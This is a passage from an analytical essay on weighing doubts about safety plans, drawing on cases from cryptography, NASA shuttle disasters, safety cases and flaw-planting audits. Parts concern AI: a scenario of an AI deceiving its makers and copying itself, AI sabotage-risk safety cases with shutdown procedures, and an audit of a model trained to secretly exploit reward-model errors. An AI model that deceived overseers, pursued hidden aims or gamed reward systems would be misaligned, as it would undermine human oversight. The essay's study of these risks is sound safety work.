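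People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and his predictions would have looked very accurate.

A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have met these conditions. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he knew how each would do. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling didn't go away. He and Klein found that skilled and unskilled intuitions feel the same to the person having them.

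Nobody meets both conditions for a technology without precedent. No one has watched a hundred attempts to control an AI system far more capable than its makers and learned which ones worked. People who work with AI every day get feedback only about today's systems. Kahneman and Klein warn that expertise is often "fractionated", meaning that someone can be skilled at one task but not at a similar-looking one. For example, auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at noticing fraud.

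A reviewer may be uneasy because a design is unfamiliar, rather than because they expect it to fail. Klein emphasises that one mark of genuine experts is recognising when a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern, even if they don't yet know what is wrong. An engineer who has reviewed hundreds of designs might be able to judge that a new one is unlike any of them without being able to judge whether it will fail. The first judgement needs much less support than the second, and it is a reason to examine the design more closely.

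### Detail makes a case more convincing and less probable

A reviewer with no skilled intuition to set against a persuasive argument still has reasons not to be persuaded too easily. One comes from an experiment in Amos Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy. They asked 115 people at a conference of professional forecasters about events in the coming year. Half estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The rest estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. An invasion followed by a suspension can't be more probable than a suspension alone, but the average estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the whole story easier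 to believe.

A detailed account of how a plan will work can become more convincing as it gets longer, because each stage explains the next. But the chance that every stage will go as described falls with each added stage. Some added details may still make the plan safer, such as a backup that works when the main safeguard fails, because it gives the plan a second way to succeed.

The fallacy also affects pessimists. A vivid story in which an AI deceives its makers, copies itself to other computers and builds a weapon is less probable than the general claim that the AI will somehow cause a disaster, because each episode in the story could go differently. However, showing that one episode is implausible does little to refute the general claim.

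### The outside view

Forecasters take the inside view when they judge a plan by its own details, and the outside view when they look at how similar plans have turned out. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo gave a well-known example in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). In 1976, Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum on decision-making. Everyone on the team, including an expert on curriculum development, guessed they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the expert how other teams had done at a similar stage. The expert said about 40% had never finished, and he couldn't think of any that had taken less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team finished eight years later.

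The expert knew the record of other teams when he made his optimistic guess, but didn't think to use it. A reviewer impressed by the details of a safety plan can easily make the same mistake. The figures for NIST's competition provide an outside view of new ciphers, which a reviewer can apply without understanding the cipher.

Simple statistics of this kind often do better than expert judgement. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared people's predictions with those of mechanical rules. The rules were clearly better in 63 studies, people were better in eight, and there was no real difference in the other 65. Klein points out that such a rule requires a set of similar past cases, and a reviewer of an unprecedented plan may not have one.

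The result depends on which cases the reviewer treats as similar. A plan to control advanced AI can be compared with new security systems that face an intelligent attacker, and about half of the nearest examples of those failed. A warning about AI can also be compared with earlier warnings that a new technology would destroy the world. All of those were wrong, but nobody would have survived to count one that was right. Both classes are relevant, and neither is obviously right. A reviewer should try several and be suspicious of anyone who offers only the class that supports what that person already believed.

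### Refusing to be persuaded

The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, defends people who won't change their minds when they lose an argument. A friend in business had complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning accepting a conclusion once they had seen a valid case for it. Alexander thinks most people are wise to lack this skill.

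Alexander learned this from reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theory that planets had nearly collided with the Earth. Velikovsky's book seemed obviously correct to him. Then the rebuttals seemed so devastating that he couldn't understand how he had ever believed it, until the replies to the rebuttals convinced him again. He stopped going back and forth only when he noticed that other cranks, whose theories contradicted Velikovsky's, were equally persuasive. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones on this subject, and that he should ignore how convincing an argument felt and believe what most archaeologists believe. A false argument was as likely to convince him as a true one, so his being convinced had a likelihood ratio of 1.

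Alexander doesn't recommend this for everyone. He is glad that some people take arguments seriously, because they are the ones who discover that a widely held belief is wrong. His policy also requires somebody to defer to. Archaeologists have studied the Bronze Age for a long time, but there is no equivalent body of settled opinion about a new plan for controlling AI. If everyone else is relying on the reviewer, the reviewer's helplessness leaves nobody to check the plan. Such a reviewer does better to admit that the argument is beyond them and ask for someone who can tell good arguments of this kind from bad ones.

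The philosopher G. E. Moore had a bolder reply to clever arguments. In lectures he gave in 1910 and 1911, he considered some of David Hume's principles, which seemed to imply that nobody can know that a material object exists. Moore answered that he knew the pencil in front of him existed, and that he couldn't know this if Hume's principles were true, so at least one of them must be false. He didn't need to say which one, because he was more certain about the pencil than about any philosophical principle.

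A safety argument might have 20 premises that together imply that the plan will work. If each seems 99% certain and they are independent, there is about an 82% chance that all of them are true. A reviewer who believes this can't also believe that the plan has only a 10% chance of working. One of the two beliefs has to change, but logic alone doesn't determine which. If the reviewer has better grounds for expecting failure than for trusting all 20 premises, they should conclude that some premise is less certain than it looks.

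Moore had excellent grounds for believing that the pencil existed, because he could see it and had spent his life among such objects. Few reviewers have grounds that strong for believing that a plan will fail. Rejecting an argument because its conclusion seems false becomes dogmatic when nothing could change the belief behind the rejection. Gilbert Harman published a puzzle of Saul Kripke's about this in 1973. If I know that something is true, then any evidence against it must be misleading, so it seems that I could decide in advance to ignore that evidence. Harman answered that new evidence can destroy the knowledge that was supposed to justify ignoring it.

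Reviewers can check whether their confidence changes as much as the evidence warrants. Suppose a reviewer gives a plan a 10% chance of working. The designers then run three independent tests, each of which a sound plan would always pass and a flawed plan would pass half the time. If the plan passes all three, the reviewer's confidence should rise to 47%. A reviewer who still says 10%, and can't explain what was wrong with the tests, has not weighed the evidence against their intuition.

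### Chen's algorithm

In April 2024, cryptographers had to judge a long, detailed and alarming argument. In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, Chen (2024) claimed to have found a fast quantum algorithm for certain versions of learning with errors, where the task is to recover a secret list of numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. Several of NIST's chosen replacements for older ciphers depend on problems of this type. The algorithm couldn't yet break them, as Chen explained, but if it was correct, improved versions might.

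The paper was about 60 pages long, and its algorithm had nine steps. In *That IACR preprint*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2024) called the paper a serious effort by a serious researcher and said he didn't know whether it was right. He had asked the world's experts on quantum algorithms for lattice problems, and none was ready to give a verdict. He couldn't get even a rough intuition for why the algorithm should work.

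Other people had conflicting intuitions. One commenter on Aaronson's blog guessed that the algorithm wouldn't hold up. Another, Dan Simon, wrote that he had expected something like it for years, since the obstacles had never seemed fundamental to him. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, wasn't surprised either, because he thought cryptographers hadn't analysed lattice systems nearly enough to be confident in them. There was also a little evidence from precedent. In 2016, Lior Eldar and Peter Shor had claimed a quantum algorithm for a related lattice problem, and according to another commenter it seemed plausible for only a day or so before Oded Regev pointed out the mistake.

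Meanwhile, people looked for errors. In a thread on a post-quantum cryptography forum (D P, 2024), some participants were already comparing Chen's formulas with the parameters of particular ciphers. Divesh Aggarwal told them that this was premature and that checking whether the result was correct mattered most. Within two days, four hundred people joined an online group for working through the paper. On 16 April, *A Note on Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Shmueli, 2024) reported an error, but Chen replied that it wasn't a problem.

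Two days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a different error, in Step 9, and Chen announced that he didn't know how to fix it. The step stretches part of a quantum state over a longer range, which gives the required result only if the state repeats at a particular interval. In the original paper, Chen wrote that he would "double check" this and verified it by two methods, but the state doesn't repeat in that way. Chen explained in his correction that counting terms also reveals the mistake, because the stretched state should contain many more than his formula gave it.

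Highly motivated experts took eight days to find the flaw in the argument. Its author had checked the faulty step twice in print, so a passage that promises to double-check a step should give readers little reassurance. A reader who had reasoned like Moore, and said that lattice problems are too hard for the argument to be right, would have been correct about the paper. But the flaw should not have made that reader surer that lattice problems are hard, because a faulty argument can have a true conclusion. *Beyond LWE* (2026) describes a repair that Zhang has since proposed, which would restore Chen's result only if several further assumptions hold. HAWK, which also relied on a lattice problem, turned out to have a serious weakness.

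In this case, the detailed argument was that there was danger, while many people's instinct was that things were safe, the reverse of the situation in Tokyo. So the case is a warning against accepting any long argument before others have checked it, even an argument that a plan will fail. The experts who declined to give a verdict handled it best, and they lost little by waiting, since nobody had a quantum computer that could run the algorithm.

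### Quantum error correction

Quantum computing is a case where expert doubt proved wrong. In the 1990s, many physicists suspected that large quantum computers could never work, because even the slightest outside disturbance spoils the quantum states they compute with. Rolf Landauer of IBM proposed that quantum computing papers carry a warning that the scheme probably wouldn't work. In 1996, Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond argued in *Physics Today* that correcting errors would become exceedingly difficult beyond a few operations unless somebody discovered new physics. Both men spent their careers observing how fragile quantum states decay, and Haroche later won a Nobel Prize for such experiments, so their intuition deserved respect by Kahneman and Klein's standards.

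They also had strong arguments. An ordinary computer protects data by keeping several copies and comparing them, but quantum mechanics makes it impossible to copy an unknown state. Measuring the state to check for changes will usually change it. A quantum bit can also drift by any small amount, whereas an ordinary bit can only flip.

In 1995, Peter Shor showed how to get around all three obstacles. His scheme spreads one quantum bit over nine, so that no single one holds the information. The computer then measures only whether the nine agree in certain respects, which reveals where an error is without revealing the data. The measurement also turns a small drift into either no error or a definite error that the computer can undo. Within a few years, several groups had proved that a quantum computer can run for as long as anyone likes if each operation's error rate is below a certain threshold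 and errors are not too strongly correlated.

A proof about an idealised machine doesn't show that anybody can build one, and it took almost three decades to test the central prediction convincingly. In 2024, researchers at Google reported in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* that each increase in the size of their code roughly halved the error rate. They protected stored data but did not run a large computation. Error correction was very hard to achieve, as Haroche and Raimond had expected, but it didn't require the new physics they thought it would.

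Someone who dismissed quantum error correction in 1994 because it sounded like getting something for nothing had a reasonable intuition. By 1997, they needed to find a fault in the proofs or explain why real errors would violate their assumptions. The physicists' doubts were useful because they named particular obstacles, so Shor knew what he had to overcome and anyone could see when he had done it. A doubter who said only that quantum computers would not work would have given him no specific problem to solve and would never have had to concede.

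### Challenger and Columbia

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would make the rubber rings between sections of each booster too stiff to seal the joints properly. Hot gas had got past a ring on the coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C). According to the Presidential Commission's report on the accident (1986), the engineer Roger Boisjoly testified that when asked to quantify his concern, he had no data to do so, but knew that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

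NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The joint that failed was about 28°F (−2°C) at launch. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died.

Boisjoly had more than a feeling to support his view. He had inspected rings from earlier flights, and laboratory tests had shown that cold rubber was slow to spring back into shape. The people on the call also had more evidence than they used. They discussed only the flights with ring damage, and because one of those had flown at 75°F, temperature didn't seem to matter much. The Commission also looked at the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had ring damage, compared with three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about one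 in 300.

Nobody could have used these figures to calculate the chance of disaster at 28°F, because no shuttle had ever launched in such cold. But somebody could have worked out the figures that evening, and they would have turned an unquantified worry into a strong argument. When experienced people are uneasy but can't say how worried they should be, a good response is to help them work it out.

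Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, told the Commission that he and his colleagues had found themselves trying to prove that the booster wouldn't work, and couldn't. Boisjoly said that this was the reverse of a normal review, in which the engineers would have had to show that it was safe to fly.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) described the same reversal 17 years later. During Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam insulation struck the left wing. A team of engineers wanted pictures from military satellites or telescopes to see whether the wing was damaged. Managers wanted to know whether the pictures were mandatory. The engineers couldn't show that they were without knowing how bad the damage was, and they needed the pictures to find that out, so nobody took any. Hot gas entered the wing as the shuttle returned on 1 February, and another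 seven people died. In a later test, investigators fired foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. They were treating those flights as evidence of safety, much like the engineer with the fourth bridge.

Both cases come from investigations of fatal accidents. No commission studies a flight that returned safely after managers overruled worried engineers, and shuttle engineers must have raised many concerns that came to nothing, so we can't learn from these reports how often such worries are right. But the engineers were asking for very little. Waiting for warmer weather would have meant a short delay, and taking pictures of Columbia's wing would have been even less of a burden. The Board thought that if NASA had discovered the damage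 early enough, a rescue by another shuttle would have been challenging but feasible. When lives are at stake, even a worry that is right one time in a hundred can justify such small precautions.

### Who has to prove what

Computer security researchers often expect the opposite of what Boisjoly expected. They want a critic who thinks a system has a hole to demonstrate a working attack, called a proof of concept. This rule keeps people from chasing imaginary problems, and a working attack ends most disputes, as it did with SIKE.

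The security rule also corrects for a bias in how people remember predictions. Someone who warns that a new tool will have security flaws looks wise if it does, but people forget the warning if it doesn't. A person who issues enough vague warnings will therefore gain a reputation for foresight. Under the rule, someone who predicts that AI systems will develop a dangerous tendency should first show it in a small model, then in a more realistic one. If the problem keeps disappearing as the tests become more realistic, other people should trust that critic's next prediction less.

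Cryptographers also follow Schneier's rule that a design must withstand years of attacks before people trust it, which puts the burden of proof on the designer. This is reasonable because when a system needs every part to work and people are unsure about each part, they have reason to expect it to fail.

A critic has to show an attack before anyone should announce that a cipher is broken, but that rule doesn't settle whether a bank should rely on the cipher. For that, the designer has to show a track record. Most new plans are neither broken nor ready for use. At both NASA meetings, people were deciding whether to rely on something, but they applied the rule for declaring it broken.

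However, critics who never have to demonstrate anything are a real problem. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The three have a stake in the dispute, since they founded Mechanize, a company whose work their critics say will destroy the world. They object that the book relies on parables, and that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems can't be tested on current ones. They ask for a theory that has passed some test, not for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists.

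Some critics compare the book's reasoning to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office. The colleague might be planning to poison everyone, and a poisoner would also act friendly, but without specific evidence the suspicion is absurd. The comparison is only partly fair. We can dismiss the poisoning theory because we have long experience of people sharing food at work and know it is usually harmless, but we have no such experience with AI systems more capable than people.

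The complaint is stronger when it concerns evidence that counts in only one direction. Yudkowsky and Soares cite several cases of AI systems behaving badly as support for their theory, so good behaviour must count against it. They can still say that good behaviour counts only slightly, because companies train their systems to seem friendly. They do call such systems a noisy source of evidence. They would repeat Earl Warren's mistake only if they treated good behaviour as a further sign of danger.

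Readers of the essay replied that a logical argument is also evidence. One commenter pointed out that some failures might not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers produce one in a weaker system, people dismiss it as a toy example. This is a fair reply if the argument has premises that others can examine, but it doesn't help a critic who offers only a sense of foreboding.

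Barnett and colleagues also deny that people will get only one attempt. They expect a long period in which AI systems, like Microsoft, are too strong to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world, and they expect people to find and fix problems during it. The disagreement about proof therefore depends partly on whether early mistakes can be reversed. If they are right, it is reasonable to go ahead and ask critics to point to actual failures. But if an early mistake would be final, people cannot wait for an actual failure, because it would already be a disaster they could not undo.

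### How much a doubt can justify

A doubt can be strong enough to justify delaying a plan but too weak to justify abandoning it. Suppose a plan gains 100 units if it works and loses 1,000 if it fails. Each month of delay loses 10 units but allows a search with a 50% chance of finding a fatal flaw if there is one. If the search finds a flaw, the designers abandon the plan. Delay is worthwhile if the chance of a fatal flaw is above 2%, because half of 2% of 1,000 is 10. Abandoning the plan without further search is better than running it only if the chance is above about 9%.

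A reviewer who puts the chance at 1% should let the plan go ahead. If the same reviewer then feels a kind of unease that is five times as common with flawed plans as with sound ones, the chance rises to about 5%. This justifies a month's search but not a veto. If the search finds nothing, the chance drops to about 2.5%, which justifies a second month. After another empty search it is about 1.2%, and the plan should go ahead even if the unease hasn't gone away. (This assumes that the second search is as likely to succeed as the first.)

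Treating a disaster as an infinite loss does not remove the need to compare probabilities. It may seem to justify rejecting any proposal over the slightest worry, but doing nothing can lead to the same disaster, and that loss would be infinite too.

Before acting on a feeling that a plan will fail, a reviewer should ask what kind of case the feeling comes from. If the answer is "It reminds me of three projects that went wrong", other people can examine those projects and ask about similar ones that went right. The reviewer should then ask how often such feelings have been correct, counting the false alarms. The best way to find out is to write down each doubt before the outcome is known. The reviewer should also be able to say what would weaken the feeling. Boisjoly, for example, would have been content to launch at 53°F.

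Even if someone can't give a good answer to any of these questions about a feeling, it can still be a reason to look further for flaws, as long as the search takes little time and effort. Kahneman and Klein recommend Klein's premortem exercise, in which team members imagine that their plan has already failed disastrously and spend two minutes writing down why. People apparently produce more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain, and the exercise gives someone with a vague worry a reason to voice it before the team commits to the plan.

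An intuition that a plan is unsafe can justify delaying it if waiting would do little harm compared with the possible loss, and if the intuition comes from someone with relevant experience or from several people with different backgrounds who reached it independently. The delay should have an end date, and somebody should say what the extra time is for and what result would allow the plan to proceed. The engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing, for example, could say what they needed the time for.

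An unexplained feeling should be enough to veto a plan permanently only if the person has a measured record on similar plans, or if the failure would be irreversible and the plan was doubtful to begin with. In the second case, the veto is justified mostly by the low prior and the stakes, and the reviewer can state both openly.

Wentworth's judgement about monsters and AI overseers belongs mainly in that second category. He has no track record on such plans, because nobody has, but he can name the class he means, which is clever schemes for controlling things people don't understand. He has also described what knowledge would make him more hopeful. This is enough to justify delay and a much harder search for flaws. To justify a veto, he needs his argument that the plans are brittle, which other people can examine in a way they can't examine his intuition.

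## What makes an empty review count for more

Wentworth's doubts may justify a longer search for flaws, but if the mayor's advisers reread the document with the same knowledge, they will probably miss the same flaws again. To make a review more informative, the mayor can try to raise d, the chance that it finds a flaw if there is one, or at least have somebody measure d. The mayor can also ask for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone anticipating how the proposal would fail.

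### Writing the doubts down

In industries such as nuclear power and military aviation, engineers often have to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They divide that claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. A reason to doubt any part of the argument is called a defeater. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case claims that the battery has enough charge to complete the flight. A critic can object that the battery monitor may be out of calibration. Until someone checks, the monitor's reading doesn't support the claim.

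*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter kind of safety case, in which every step should follow logically from the claims below it. Suppose engineers argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with every hazard on a list. The conclusion follows only if the list is complete, so they have to state and defend that as a separate claim. Under this rule, the mayor's advisers would have to defend the claim that they had thought of every way the monsters could destroy Tokyo. They probably couldn't, but the mayor would at least see that the plan depends on that claim.

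In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe what happens to a doubt. It may start as just a note that something seems wrong with a step. Someone later dismisses it or turns it into a specific objection, which the engineers investigate. If the objection is right, they change the argument or the system. If it is wrong, they record why, so that later reviewers with the same worry can check their reasons. Until they resolve the objection, they treat the claim it concerns as unsupported rather than false.

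Engineers can also accept a doubt without resolving it, such as the chance that a system designed to tolerate two faults will one day have three. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, insist that people make such decisions consciously and record them. Small doubts can add up, so ten of one kind might be acceptable when 100 would not be.

The method requires engineers to separate what they measured from what they want to conclude. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces counted bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat, and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the engines still needed extra armour most. They had fewer holes because the count covered only surviving aircraft, and aircraft hit in the engine tended not to come back.

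Bloomfield and Rushby tell engineers to stop when they are confident that no overlooked doubt would change the decision. But that confidence comes only from looking for further doubts and finding none, which is another empty search. A written record lets an outsider see which doubts the engineers considered and judge how hard they looked, but it doesn't remove this problem.

Reviewers learn more from reading the doubts a team raised than from counting them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to express confidence as the number of defeaters (doubts about the argument) resolved out of the total, and points out that the proposal doesn't define how much confidence should rise with that number. A team that has resolved ten out of ten may have searched thoroughly, or it may have missed other defeaters.

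### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most likely touched a very hot pipe. The danger had been in the design for decades. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, and Haddon-Cave thought that work was the best chance to find the problem.

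He found that the people who wrote it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that they treated the work as paperwork. When BAE Systems presented its part as finished in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and it didn't tell its customer. QinetiQ, the project's independent adviser, approved the work without having read BAE Systems' reports. Approval that a company would have given whether or not the aircraft was safe has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it was no evidence of safety.

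The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that confirmation bias affects even careful people. Those who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that designers believe in their designs whether or not they write the argument down, and that a written argument at least gives a critic something to attack. Haddon-Cave found the faults in the Nimrod case partly by reading it. He recommended keeping such documents but making them much shorter and calling them "risk cases", so that the name wouldn't imply that the system was safe.

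Bloomfield and Rushby share Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, and they suggest a remedy close to the one she wanted, in which a separate team writes a countercase. The countercase argues that the system is unsafe and needs only one strong objection to succeed. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems, held two workshops at which outside experts looked for defeaters. These remedies are a fair answer to Leveson if the critics have time, access and a reason to try, though the Nimrod nominally had an independent reviewer and it made no difference.

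### Safety cases for AI

AI researchers have started to borrow these methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Part of the illustrative argument is that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on three activities, including an emergency shutdown procedure, and on the developer moving from each to the next without delay. A successful drill supports the claim about the shutdown, but a critic objects that staff might not follow the procedure under pressure, a risk that a reviewer who looked only at the AI would have missed.

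Barrett and colleagues then tried to calculate how much confidence the argument deserved. To be 95% confident in a fragment with only seven components, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each, because 0.993 to the power of seven is about 0.95. They doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in claims about the future.

Under the two formulas they used, deleting a branch of the argument, along with its evidence, raises the score, because there are fewer doubts to combine. Bloomfield and Rushby had pointed this out themselves. Engineers are supposed to notice that the argument no longer supports its conclusion and repair it, but someone who looked only at the score would reward the deletion. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby added a note saying that they no longer recommend either formula for general use. Their *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* offers a replacement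 that accounts for how far the smaller claims depend on one another. The figure of 99.3% is therefore more useful as a warning about long chains of claims than as a target. Many practitioners distrust such numbers anyway. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one a positive opinion.

Barrett and colleagues got the probabilities at the bottom of the argument from a panel of language models instead of human experts. Other people can therefore repeat the procedure, but if the models share an error, repeating the procedure will reproduce it.

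They also recommend that people outside the company look for defeaters. In October 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of a report in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with every part of the argument. Outside reviewers like METR can check the reasoning, but they must rely on the company for many of the facts. If the company is mistaken about how its staff use and monitor a model, reviewers who never see the records will probably repeat the mistake.

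A developer can also make a safety case look well tested by filling it with easy objections. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn of "confidence-inflating" defeaters (doubts about an argument) and of "defeater hacking", in which people choose, omit or misclassify defeaters to make an argument look robust. They also found published defeaters that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives an engineer nothing to investigate.

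Their remedy is a standard card for each doubt. It records which claim the doubt challenges, who raised it and what they know about the subject, why it matters, why anyone dismissed it, and what risk remains after a repair. In one of their examples, a drone combines several sensors to detect nearby aircraft. Its safety case assumed that the sensors would compensate for one another's errors, but combining badly calibrated sensors can make the errors worse. The card also records that the repair isn't available on every type of drone, which simply marking the doubt "resolved" would have hidden.

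Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on drones and on molecular devices made of DNA, but not on advanced AI. They haven't yet tested whether the cards help reviewers find more flaws, and they admit that people could still fill them in misleadingly. An outside team could check for this by listing its own doubts before it sees the developer's. If most of the outsiders' serious doubts are missing from the developer's cards, the developer hasn't looked very hard.

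### Planting known flaws

The experimenters put errors into journal manuscripts to learn about referees in general. The mayor can use the same method to find out how good a particular review is. Someone outside the review team adds flaws to the plan, keeps a secret list of them, and removes them afterwards.

Airport security services already do something similar. Their X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a weapon to a picture of a real bag and record whether the screener noticed it. This measures d during ordinary work, and it probably also raises d, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers missed 7% of targets in a visual search when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Serious flaws in plans that have reached a final review may also be rare, so a reviewer who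 does well in a training exercise full of errors could do much worse on a real plan. Planting flaws in the document under review is therefore better than using a separate exercise.

Suppose the mayor thinks the Godzilla plan is 40% likely to be sound. An engineer plants 20 flaws in it, and the reviewers find 12 of them but no real flaws. The best guess for d, the chance that the reviewers would find a real flaw if there were one, is then 60%. That gives the empty review a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which should raise the mayor's confidence to about 63%.

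This assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones. But the engineer could plant only flaws that somebody had thought of. If a fifth of real flaws are unlike any on the engineer's list and the reviewers would miss them all, d falls to 48% and the mayor's confidence rises only to 56%. The sample is also small. Even if the planted flaws were perfectly realistic, finding 12 out of 20 is consistent with any d between about 39% and 78%, so the mayor's confidence could be anywhere from 52% to 75%.

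These gains are modest, but without the planted flaws the mayor would have had to guess. If the reviewers had found only two of the 20, their report of no real flaws would have raised the mayor's confidence from 40% to 43%, and the mayor would have known to find other reviewers. The planted flaws they missed also help in choosing the next reviewer, who should be a radio engineer if most of those flaws concerned the radio link to Godzilla.

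A planted flaw as trivial as a misspelled monster's name would test only whether the reviewers had read the page. The engineer would learn more by planting flaws that ruined similar plans, flaws that designers fixed in earlier drafts, and conflicts between parts that are harmless on their own.

Samuel Marks and colleagues tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting errors in the systems that score AI models' answers, and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the aim. The three teams that could examine the inside of the model and its training data all discovered the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. One hidden aim and four teams are too few to estimate d, but the result suggests that access matters. If a company gives outside reviewers only the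 access an ordinary customer would have, their failure to find anything is weak evidence of safety.

### Looking in a different way

How much a clean second review adds depends on how surprising that result would be after the first. Suppose a program has passed a set of tests and its engineers now think it is 50% likely to be free of faults. More tests of the same kind would probably go well even if the program has a fault, say 90% of the time. If they do, the engineers' confidence should rise only to 53%. An analysis of the program's code might miss the same fault only 20% of the time. If that finds nothing, their confidence should rise to 83%. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, in general, the best additional evidence is something that would be surprising given the earlier evidence alone, but not if the claim is true.

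Separate teams won't necessarily search differently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than programs with independent faults would have. Some parts of the problem were apparently hard for everybody. Reviewers working separately could overlook the same things for the same reason, so the mayor should give them different tasks. One could read the proof, another could build a small version of the control system, and a third could study how earlier attempts to control large animals had failed.

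A reward for finding flaws gives people a reason to keep looking after they find nothing in the obvious places. But an unclaimed reward is weak evidence unless somebody knows who tried. In 2021, Microsoft offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a reduced version of the cipher SIKE. The flaw was there all along, but nobody claimed the money for about a year, and then the new attack on SIKE solved the challenge in minutes. Good reviewers may also have better uses for their time than trying for a prize. The mayor might do better to pay a few experts for their time, so that they don't lose money by looking hard at a sound plan, and add a bonus for each serious flaw they demonstrate.

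Klein's premortem, the exercise of imagining that a plan has already failed, takes almost no effort. Its best-known support comes from an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. They asked people to explain events, and people gave more reasons when they treated an event as certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. The researchers counted the reasons but didn't check whether they were correct, so the experiment doesn't support Klein's later claim that this kind of exercise makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

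In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself on 178 students, who assessed a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Students who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways. That could be an improvement if people are usually overconfident, but a reviewer can lose confidence in a sound plan too. To find out whether a premortem raises d, researchers would have to give people both sound plans and plans with planted flaws, then count the flaws found and the false alarms. Even without that evidence, doing a premortem before a review is sensible, as long as nobody treats it as evidence that the plan is safe.

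### Simpler designs and proofs

The methods described so far work only if somebody thinks of the failure. In his 1980 Turing Award lecture, the computer scientist Tony Hoare said that software can be designed either to be so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies or to be so complicated that it has no obvious ones. A review that finds no flaws looks much the same for both kinds of design, but it is strong evidence of safety only for the simple kind.

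Reviewers can check everything if a design is simple enough. A control panel with ten on-off switches has 1,024 possible settings, so an engineer could try them all in a day and wouldn't need to guess which combination is dangerous. A panel with 40 switches has about 1.1 trillion settings, and trying them all would take 35 years at a thousand a second.

A simple safeguard can also protect people from flaws in something complicated. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, several of them fatal. Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found that one of the software faults responsible also existed in an earlier machine, the Therac-20. There the fault only blew fuses, because independent protective circuits prevented overdoses. Whoever installed those circuits didn't need to know about the fault. The designers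 of the Therac-25 left out such protection and relied on the software.

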